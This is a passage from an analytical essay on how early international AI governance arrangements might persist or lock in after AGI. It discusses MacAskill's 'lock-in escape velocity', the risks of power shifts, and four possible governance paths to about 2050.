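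MacAskill's last premise is that leaders who can extend their power usually try to. He thinks they could do it in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it would work depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If each stage had a 10 percent chance of failure, about 35 percent of such governments would get through ten stages. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved at every stage, about 81 percent would last indefinitely.

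Longer lives might not keep leaders in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because rivals remove most of them before they die of old age. They also acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders could never change. They claim that such institutions would be feasible, but say much less about how likely they are.

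The argument is strong enough to take seriously, but it depends on solving alignment and on an unusual concentration of power or trust. It gives little reason to expect permanent institutions soon after AGI arrives, and even less reason to expect them to grow out of current intergovernmental arrangements.

### What would be locked in

Today's arrangements would have to survive the arrival of AGI to shape later governance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have regarded shifts in power as a cause of war. It also raises the possibility that a state with superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. Even without a war, agreements might be among the first things to break down, since that state would no longer have to fear retaliation.

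This argument and the one for lock-in could both be right, but at different times. A sudden shift in power might first destroy existing agreements, and the winner might then make its own rules permanent. A slower shift would give governments time to adjust their agreements, but would be less likely to give anyone the dominance that lock-in requires.

The exception would be an agreement that limited the winner in advance. After watching many games end in conflict, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see a guarantee of each state's autonomy as critical, because it would give the losing side less reason to attack. They also recognise that the winner could break its promise, which is the main difficulty. No current AI arrangement contains such a guarantee.

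The rules most likely to become permanent are the ones that the leading country already uses. MacAskill gives the example of the American constitution. If the United States builds superintelligence first and bases its new institutions on liberal ideas, its founders will have influenced the very distant future. The rules that a leading company gives its models might also be more likely to last. To become permanent, an international declaration would have to be specific enough for a machine to enforce and acceptable to whoever held power.

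Few of today's AI texts come close to being rules a machine could enforce. The OECD's definition of AI may well still be in use in 2045, but on its own it requires nothing of anyone. The Shenzhen understanding sets an expectation for two governments, but no machine could enforce it until they defined "involved". Older bans on weapons of mass destruction are better candidates for machine enforcement, and Finnveden and colleagues list such a ban among the goals an AGI could preserve.

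Early AI arrangements could still have some influence through whatever governments negotiate next. MacAskill's essay *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought in January 2026, considers one such agreement. The drafters of such a convention would need definitions, testing methods and a procedure for reporting incidents, and they would probably start with existing ones. Their text might then last much longer than the arrangements it drew on.

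### Four paths to about 2050

Schiff asks how future AI governance might vary. It could be more or less centralised, strictly or loosely enforced, and easy or hard to revise. Companies could lead it or share control, and it could cover a few technical problems or many effects on society. Schiff notes that these features tend to occur in particular combinations, and uses aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software as four models. Combined with the arguments about crises and lock-in, this approach suggests four possible paths.

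If layering continues, governments keep adding rules to existing texts. Many of today's bodies survive under new names, and their definitions gradually enter binding law. Aviation is a hopeful model because a UN agency oversees common rules that countries enforce strictly, but AI rules would have to become far more demanding to resemble it. Schiff expects major laws to be harder to update now that the AI Act is in force, so governments may find it easier to add new rules than to fix old ones. An early sign of continued layering would be a regulator outside the network of AI safety institutes requiring companies to follow the network's testing methods.

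In a different scenario, lapse and replacement, forums lose their purpose and stop meeting, a serious incident follows, and leaders create something new in a hurry. The first sign could come as early as 2027, if the UN does not renew its dialogue after May and no country offers to host a summit after Geneva's. Early arrangements could still shape the replacement if negotiators reused their texts, and the first draft that governments circulated after the incident would show whether they had. Countries left out of the negotiations would have little say. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developing countries had limited influence over the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, although the crisis had hurt them too.

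Rival blocs may already be forming. The American-led and Chinese-led groups could both last for decades, each with its own tests, suppliers and training programmes. Early choices would then have a lasting effect within each bloc but little effect on relations between them. A channel for communicating about incidents might continue, as some Cold War agreements on preventing accidents have, without leading to common limits. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. If it had to leave one, or if regulators in one bloc stopped accepting the other's test results, the division would be much harder to reverse.

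Early lock-in is the least likely path before 2050, but it would have the largest consequences. A dominant state might impose permanent rules, or several powers might agree to let AI systems enforce a treaty. A modest precursor would be chips that automatically report how their owners use them, which Wilkinson and colleagues list among the technologies governments may need. Governments could require such chips under an ordinary treaty and drop the requirement later. The sign of lock-in would be an enforcement system that no member could switch off and that the members together had no procedure to change.
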